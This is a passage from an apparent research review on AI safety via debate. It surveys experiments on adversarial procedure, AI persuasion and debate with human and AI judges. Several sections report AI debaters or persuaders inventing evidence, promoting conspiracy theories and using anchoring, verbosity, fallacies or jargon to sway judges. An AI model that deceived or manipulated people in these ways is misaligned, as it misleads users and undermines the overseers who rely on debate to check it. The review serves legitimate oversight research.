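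In practice, senders showed high numbers and hid lower ones. When a sender stayed silent, many receivers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high, so senders gained by hiding low numbers. Senders predicted fairly accurately how receivers would react. Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical, but a debate judge rarely learns afterwards what a debater left out, and so has to rely on an informed opponent to point it out during the debate.

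### Competing experts who may lie

The experts in *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) could lie, unlike the senders in disclosure experiments. The participants were 324 adults enrolled in undergraduate classes. They answered math problems from the SAT, a US college entrance test, and each problem had two possible answers. They had 60 seconds per problem, gained 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

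For each problem, the experimenters showed the correct answer to two randomly chosen participants, who acted as experts. One expert earned 50 cents for every other participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every wrong answer. The other expert's payments were reversed. Both could recommend either answer. The other participants knew that the experts had opposite interests but not which one was on their side.

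Standard theory predicts that people will ignore such statements, because an expert who says "a" is as likely to be the liar as one who says "b". The experimenters then added penalties for lying, checks that replaced false statements with true ones, or a chance for the experts to exchange reasons. The table shows the percentage-point change in the experts' truthfulness relative to competition alone, and in the participants' accuracy relative to people who worked without experts.

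| Condition | Experts telling the truth | Participants answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14* |
| $15 penalty for every lie | +44 | +56 |
| $1 penalty for every lie | +41 | +51 |
| Every statement checked | +22* | +54 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5* | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Experts exchange reasons | −11* | +44 |

*\*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.*

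Competition alone helped mainly when both experts gave the same answer. Participants seem to have assumed that two opponents who agree must be telling the truth, and they were nearly always right, because both experts lied on only two occasions. That assumption is less safe when opponents share mistaken beliefs, as copies of one AI model may.

Surprisingly, a $1 penalty for lying made experts truthful about as often as a $15 penalty. An expert who wanted wrong answers gained 50 cents for each wrong answer and lost 50 cents for each correct one, so misleading all 11 participants could improve the expert's payoff by at most $11. The $15 penalty exceeds that gain, but the $1 penalty should deter only an expert who expects to mislead no more than one person.

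These penalties are hard to copy in AI debate because the experimenters knew every answer and could punish every lie, and a developer who could do that would not need a debate. The condition with a 50% chance of a check and a $1 penalty is more realistic, since a developer may be able to check a sample of claims. It worked almost as well as punishing every lie, whereas the same chance of a check without a penalty did not make experts more truthful. Checking half of all statements would still take a lot of expert time when each check takes several hours.

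The condition in which the experts exchanged reasons is closest to AI debate. Each expert could give up to three reasons and see the other's before replying, and the participants read the transcript. The expert who gained from correct answers always told the truth and the other always lied, so the participants always saw one vote for each answer and could not tell from the votes which was right. Their improvement must have come from the reasons, which suggests that true arguments had an advantage over false ones here.

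But the truth has an advantage in mathematics problems, because someone who sees the right reason can often check it. The experts were also fellow students, who could pick their reasons from a short list of correct and incorrect ones. A more skilled liar might have persuaded more people. In a related experiment by Boudreau, participants got only 83% of the problems right even though the experimenters had verified every statement the expert made.

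### What the contest costs

Guerra and colleagues studied how much people spend on winning. In their experiment, 234 students in Lausanne played doctors and patients in malpractice disputes over 100 units of money. A doctor could pay to be careful, which made harm to the patient less likely. If a case went to court, each side chose how much to spend. The court then added a bonus to the amount spent by the side in the right, and the side with the higher total won. The bonus was 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version, where it represented evidence the judge had gathered.

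The side in the right won more often under the inquisitorial procedure, but the larger bonus made this likely from the start, so the result is weak evidence about real procedures. The experiment is more informative about litigants' behaviour. Without settlement talks, they spent an average of 53 units under the adversarial procedure and 41 under the inquisitorial one, while the theory predicted 40 and 15. After settlement talks failed, they spent 75 and 51. More adversarial cases settled (51%, compared with 44% of inquisitorial ones), perhaps because the threat of an expensive trial encouraged agreement.

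The adversarial version also gave more accurate results than the theory predicted. In theory, patients who sued a careful doctor would spend more than those who sued a careless one, to make up for their weaker case, but they spent about 13 units less. People who know they are in the wrong may fight less hard. An AI debater trained to win may not hold back in this way, because it will put as much effort into a false position as the reward makes worthwhile.

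### How taking a side changes what people believe

Lawyers and experts in court may not realise that they are wrong. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2019) randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the outcome favoured the side they represented. The review article *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) suggests that playing an adversarial role also distorts how people interpret the evidence and what they believe about the case.

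The same thing happens to experts who are supposed to be neutral. In an experiment published in 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues gave 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of training, as described in UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*. The participants later returned for what they thought was paid work on many sex offenders' files, but the researchers gave them all the same four files. Half met a lawyer who appeared to work for the prosecution, and half met one who appeared to work for the defence.

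Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. The difference reached 0.85 standard deviations on some files. It was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires considerable judgement, than on a scale based mostly on facts such as age and criminal record.

This design reveals error even though nobody knows the offenders' true risk. If two groups score the same file 0.85 standard deviations apart on average, at least one group must be off by 0.42 or more. But the design cannot show which group is closer to the truth, or whether the average of the two is right, since both could be too high.

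A judge should therefore not treat an advocate's sincerity as evidence. If the judge knows that the experts on both sides are biased by similar amounts, the biases in their scores may partly cancel out. The judge can rely more on claims that leave little room for interpretation.

### How much the lawyer matters

The best evidence from real trials concerns the quality of the advocates. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), James Anderson and Paul Heaton studied murder cases in Philadelphia. About one in five defendants who could not afford a lawyer got a public defender, and the court appointed private lawyers for the rest. The assignment was nearly random, so the two groups should have been about equally likely to be guilty.

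Compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. Anderson and Heaton attribute the difference partly to the appointed lawyers being poorly paid and isolated, whereas public defenders worked in teams.

A difference like this shows that some outcomes were wrong, but not which ones. Suppose courts convict 80 of 100 defendants who have one kind of lawyer and 65 of 100 who have the other. If both groups contain the same number of guilty people, whatever that number is, at least 15 of the 200 verdicts must be wrong. The weaker lawyers may have lost cases for innocent people, or the stronger ones may have won cases for guilty people.

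For the same reason, the study shows how verdicts change with the skill gap between the two sides but cannot measure the truth advantage. It does support using evenly matched debaters, since the choice of advocate made a large difference even in murder cases.

### The German alternative

In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), the law professor John Langbein argued that American courts leave too much to the parties. In German civil cases, the lawyers suggest witnesses and argue about the law, but the judge questions the witnesses and usually chooses the experts. Langbein thought this helped avoid coached witnesses and experts who say what their client pays them to say.

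Damaska describes how coaching can mislead even an honest witness. A witness who talks to a lawyer before the trial may fill gaps in memory with whatever fits the lawyer's case and later remember these additions as real. Cross-examination does not reliably correct this, because it can also make accurate testimony look doubtful.

But Damaska also sees a weakness in the continental approach. The judge has to study the file before the trial to ask useful questions, and will probably form a theory of the case. The judge may then be more receptive to answers that fit the theory. A judge who only listens can stay undecided longer, but may be unable to ask the question that would settle the matter.

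Samuel Gross replied to Langbein in 1987 that inefficient litigation can be useful, because its cost discourages people from suing. Ronald Allen and colleagues complained in 1988 that Langbein's comparison was too general about how German courts work. Neither side could settle the dispute by showing that one country's verdicts were more accurate.

Surveys of what people think of the two systems cannot show which is more accurate either, because a procedure can seem fair, or good at finding the truth, without being more accurate. Thibaut and Walker found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure. In experiments published in 2014, Justin Sevier found that people associated adversarial procedure more with justice and inquisitorial procedure more with truth.

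Diamond and Zeisel argue that the contrast between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure is exaggerated. In European courts, opposing lawyers propose evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished, while some American judges firmly control their trials. They suggest that the best procedure may lie between the extremes the experiments compared.

An AI debate could use such a mixture by letting the judge question both debaters after they have said where to look. In the house sale, the buyer would mention the sandbags and the referee would then ask about the cellar. This would combine the party's clue with the referee's neutrality, though neither of the two procedures Block and colleagues tested did so. The judge would also have to recognise evasive answers, which is hardest when the judge knows much less than the debaters.

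## How far AI persuades when nobody argues back

In a debate, the honest side has to offset the effect of the other side's arguments on the judge. Experiments in which an AI system argues alone give an idea of how large that effect can be. In most of them, a person rates a statement, chats with an AI system that argues for or against it, and then rates it again.

### AI against champion debaters

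*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well leading AI models and skilled people persuade others. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something non-political.

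| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After allowing for chance, none of the 275 online workers and debaters did better than the AI's average.

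In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donation decisions.

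When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a debate's verdict, because the judge decides straight after reading the arguments.

### The amount of information

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that had to write about as much as the debaters, at about the same speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

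The restricted AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments weaker and said they learned less, while their enjoyment ratings fell only about half as far. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The number of accurate claims alone explained less of the variation (75%). Participants also seemed unable to notice inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

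The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. In a separate experiment that varied the content, reported in *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. The ordinary version lowered their belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. A version instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8 points.

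Another version was told to be brief. It used about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, yet belief still fell by 13.8 points. Length therefore seems to matter less than facts, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. The result is compatible with Hackenburg's, because the restricted AI in that study made two-thirds fewer claims rather than one-third.

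Costello and colleagues also tested whether people resist an AI when they know it is trying to persuade them. Belief fell by 9.1 points when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when they presented the conversation as a debate. Neither drop differed reliably from the one in the ordinary version. A debate judge who knows that both speakers want to win may therefore not discount their arguments much. But the AI in this experiment was mostly right, so participants had little reason to discount its arguments.

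Giving both debaters the same word limit can remove the advantage of saying more. But a dishonest debater can still fill the space with invented facts, while an honest debater has to find real ones.

### When the AI argues for something false

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared persuasion towards and away from the truth. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so the AI arguing against a theory was usually right. The instructions allowed the AI to make up evidence, except in the experiment that required accurate arguments.

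| AI model | Shift towards the theory when the AI argued for it (points) | Shift away from it when the AI argued against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

With both unrestricted versions of GPT-4o, the two effects were statistically indistinguishable. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok moved people further towards the theories and Gemini moved them further away. A fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to support it, and belief fell by 14 points.

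The averages don't show one difference that favours the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. This could matter in a debate, where the verdict depends on which side the judge ends up on rather than the average shift.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the experiment with the newer models, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when they might spread something false. Judges who have to defend their verdicts publicly might be harder to mislead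 for the same reason, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Accurate claims and later corrections

Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the share of false claims in its case for the theories from 23% to 6%. It also made the AI much less persuasive when arguing for the theories, but not reliably less persuasive when arguing against them. The drop was partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing facts.

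When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard version's. Carefully selected true statements can mislead. For example, a model could accurately describe a secret programme that a government ran decades ago and leave the reader to infer that a similar one exists now.

After an AI had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told everyone who had talked to it that it might have used false information. These participants then talked to a second AI, which rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. In the last experiment, participants who had heard an AI argue against a theory received a similar correction, but it did not undo the effect of the AI's argument.

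This is encouraging for debate because it suggests a rebuttal can undo the effect of a false argument. But the conditions unusually favoured the second AI. The experimenters had warned participants about the first AI, the second AI could read the first one's secret instructions, and the first one had no chance to reply. In a debate, the liar can answer the rebuttal and accuse the honest debater of lying.

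### Persuasion outside the laboratory

In ordinary life, AI seems to change far fewer minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

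The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. This lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did see the covert arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. When the topic came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation, which fits the evidence that persuasion depends on the amount of information.

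Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for large effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, with Republicans spending about 90% of it, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them.

The election result is weak evidence because many other things affect an election and could hide a small effect of AI. Most of the money also went on advertisements, while the laboratory effects come from conversations. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

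Judging by the low reply rate, a better explanation is that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, as Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Linch gives more weight to the weak real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasiveness is between a typical person's and a typical professional's.

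The laboratory results are more relevant to AI debate. A judge's job is to read what the debaters write, so a debater doesn't have to compete for attention or wait for the topic to come up.

### Questions with known answers

Most of these experiments concern opinions. If someone changes their mind about a tax, that doesn't show whether the AI misled them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers and paid people for choosing the correct one. Either a human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding.

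| Persuader | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

This is the same arrangement as consultancy, with the quiz taker as judge. If persuaders argue for the right answer half the time, then by these figures quiz takers are right about 75% of the time with a human persuader and 71% with Claude. Claude is the more persuasive consultant, but it makes the judge less accurate because its advantage over human persuaders is larger when it argues for a wrong answer. One reason may be that human persuaders left little room for improvement on the right answers. The figures don't measure a truth advantage, since quiz takers already knew some of the answers.

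None of these experiments had two speakers argue against each other in front of the person they were trying to persuade. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small study of 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. Hearing more than one side may therefore weaken persuasion, but this could make people harder to move towards the truth as well as away from it.

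Suppose the effects of two opposing speakers added up. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed would raise a judge's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lower that belief by 12.1 when arguing against it, leaving the judge almost where they started. If both sides had to use accurate arguments, the judge would end up about six points closer to the truth. In a real debate the effects may not add up, because each side can respond to the other. An honest debater who exposes one invented fact may make the judge doubt the rest of the opponent's case, but a dishonest debater may be able to do the same with a false accusation.

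## Debate experiments with human judges

In a debate, the judge also hears from someone who wants to expose the first speaker's errors. Since 2022 researchers have measured whether this makes human verdicts more accurate, and the first results were negative. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. People who had read a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. In a follow-up the same year, the team added a round of counterarguments, which did not help either.

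Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer exchanges between skilled human debaters. The questions came from the same collection and were about short science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. About half of the wrong verdicts in consultancies came from consultants hiding the relevant evidence.

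In 2024, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges for an experiment with AI debaters. People who saw only the question and the possible answers were right 60% of the time, while those who read a debate were right 88% of the time. The researchers expected people who could read the whole story to score at least 89%.

They also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having the model write several versions of an argument and keeping the one an AI model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they replaced weak AI debaters with skilled people. A stronger consultant is better at defending wrong answers as well as right ones, but in a debate the honest side gets stronger too.

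### Verified quotations

Debaters in both experiments could quote from the story. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, but an exact quotation can still mislead. Suppose the question is whether a captain left his ship willingly, and in the story he says, "I will go when you carry me off." A debater can quote "I will go", and the software will verify it. The opponent then has to quote the whole sentence to show what the captain meant.

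Because the quotations are reliable and the judge can't see the text, debate helps partly by finding relevant passages for the judge. In Parrish's first study, passages that people had picked from the text made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not. In the later experiments, then, a judge who saw only the verified quotations from both sides might have done nearly as well as one who also read the arguments. Comparing the two would show how much the arguments add.

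The advantage over consultancy doesn't answer this question, because judges of debates also see better evidence. A dishonest consultant leaves out the passages that would expose the lie, while the honest side of a debate quotes them. Kenton and colleagues also consider hidden-text experiments a limited test of the theory, because future AI systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and many other abilities, not only in access to a text.

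The choice of questions also favoured the honest side. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that untimed readers had all answered correctly, so the story nearly always contained clear support for the right answer. The judges in the 2023 experiment had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand, and Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions.

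### Judges with prior beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people have opinions. They selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views from 650 candidates. The participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They took part in 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o and 448 consultancies with a single copy. In each session, GPT-4o argued for three rounds and cited sources, and the judge could question it.

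| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of mainstream and sceptical judges by the same amount, about seven points. They report that debate was most useful to mainstream judges, for whom its advantage over consultancy was 15 points, compared with 5 points for sceptical judges. The advantage differs because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The 5-point advantage for sceptical judges could be due to chance.

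Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. In those sessions, 51% of judges and 61% of mainstream judges gave up the right answer.

Judges were too confident after both procedures, but more so after consultancy. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who reported 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

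Judges were less likely to correct a wrong answer they firmly believed. Those who began with low confidence in a wrong answer corrected it in 62% of debates, compared with 33% for those who began with high confidence.

The experiment was also a fairly mild test of whether debate can overcome bias, because the two groups' accuracy before the debates differed by only about two points. Their general views on COVID-19 therefore had little effect on how well they judged these claims. Rahman and colleagues also tested human judges on claims about climate change. Across the two subjects, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

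### Judges who expect the AI to be right

Judges may also be biased towards an answer because an AI system gave it. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each person answered four questions with the help of a chatbot, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model's answer was right on three of the four. Before using the chatbot, half the participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate.

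Participants were right 55% of the time before getting any help. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer.

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. A participant who began at 50% confidence in the model's answer would on average have moved to about 74% after reading both arguments, and to about 83% without reading both. Those who read both were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

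Each participant had one question on which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered that question correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants worked out the answer by combining the model's replies or finding contradictions in them. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that lied consistently.

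A second experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning and then searching the web for about 20 minutes per question. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while accepting every answer would again have scored 75%. Their research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

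Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. The participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. If a chatbot is right 75% of the time and a person knows the answers to a random fifth of the questions, this strategy scores 80% without the person evaluating any arguments. The strategy stops helping once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

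Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds. Other researchers have shown human judges longer debates, mostly free-form ones with no rule that makes the debaters settle one claim at a time. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Debate without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, describes free-form debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debaters had no source text, so they argued from what they had learned in training, and no software checked their claims. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments.

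One pair of statements concerned US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. In the debate, one side cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't work.

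| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |

After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong switched to the right statement, while 11% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. Consultancy changed more minds but was as likely to mislead people as to correct them. It also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

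The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the judges' final accuracy was only 57.6%. With 92 people, that isn't reliably better than guessing, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could be due to chance.

The gain of 16 points may also be an overestimate. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, 58 people changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a net gain of about 10 points. This estimate rests on more people than the 16-point figure, and a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

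Prior beliefs mattered much more here than in the COVID-19 experiment. Before the debate, participants said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among those with the true general belief, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 62% to 70%. Among those with the false belief, it rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Both groups were too small for either change to be reliable on its own.

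Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned about the wider topic. After a debate about the 1970s ban, for example, they asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Of the 89 people who answered such a new question, 58% were right. This is close to the figure for people who answered the question they had seen debated, and again not reliably better than chance.

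The gain shows that debate can help human judges without verified quotations. But the gain may have come mostly from new information, since the debaters knew facts that the judges did not. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and had no domain experts check them, so they may have marked some correct verdicts as wrong.

### Panels of human judges

To test voting, Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate separately and sorted them into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of two groups in each case. The 65.3% was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

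Most of the improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of people were right after reading a debate. If three such people make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly how often the majority votes were right.

Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. In the experiment, debate doubled the accuracy of groups in which most members held the false general belief, but only to 42%.

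In one experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it online in small groups for three to ten minutes. Discussion didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Unlike people solving Wason's selection task, they couldn't check an answer that someone else explained, so they had little to go on except the debate they had just read.

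Individual confidence was a better guide. When people read a debate and judged it alone or before discussing it with others, 61% of their verdicts were right. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

### AI judges in the same experiments

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. This table shows the results for six of those judges when the researchers did not tell them beforehand what to believe.

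| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

*\*Statistically significant change.*

Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate gave them little new information and exposed them to a persuasive case for a false statement. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, lowering its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. Kenton and colleagues also found mixed results for AI judges when no text was hidden from them.

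Carro and colleagues wanted some judges to start out wrong, so they instructed the judge models to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with both kinds of belief, gaining 7 and 10 points overall.

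An AI judge that doesn't change its view in this set-up may just be following the instruction to answer from its assigned point of view, although the prompt also included an instruction to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons. The human participants held their own beliefs, so the human and AI results aren't directly comparable.

Voting by panels of AI judges did little to improve accuracy, and using seven judges instead of three made no reliable difference. Discussion could lower accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the share of correct verdicts fell from 49% to 44%.

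In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority after the debate gave up a true belief 16.5% of the time and a false one 8.6% of the time. Carro and colleagues see this as a possible challenge to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five different models, where minority judges gave up a true belief 11.1% of the time and a false one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy in these panels from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it isn't clear whether the different models or the personas produced these results.

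Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants, including each person's views on COVID-19. When the debaters knew the persona, GPT-4o with a persona reached the correct verdict in 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But the personas did not make the model judge more like a person. Its verdicts matched those of the human judges 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one.

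### Debates with a manipulative style on one side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four detective stories to test whether a debater can gain votes by changing how it argues. For each story, one AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. Both debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts. The judges read only the debate, in which each side set the scene, made its case and replied to the other.

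The researchers first generated one ordinary debate per story. They then rewrote one side's argument and reply using one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** using early information to fix the judge's first impression.
- **Verbosity:** writing at greater length, with an extra supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** using flawed reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- **Jargon:** using technical or legal-sounding terms that add no substance.

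Each technique was applied to the honest side in some versions and the dishonest side in others, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
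| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No technique had a statistically significant effect on its own, because only a fraction of the participants saw each one. The combined result is significant, but it doesn't show which techniques work.

With a shift of 8.6 points, a side that would otherwise win half its debates wins about 59% of them. That is an increase of 0.35 in log-odds, or about 60 Elo points.

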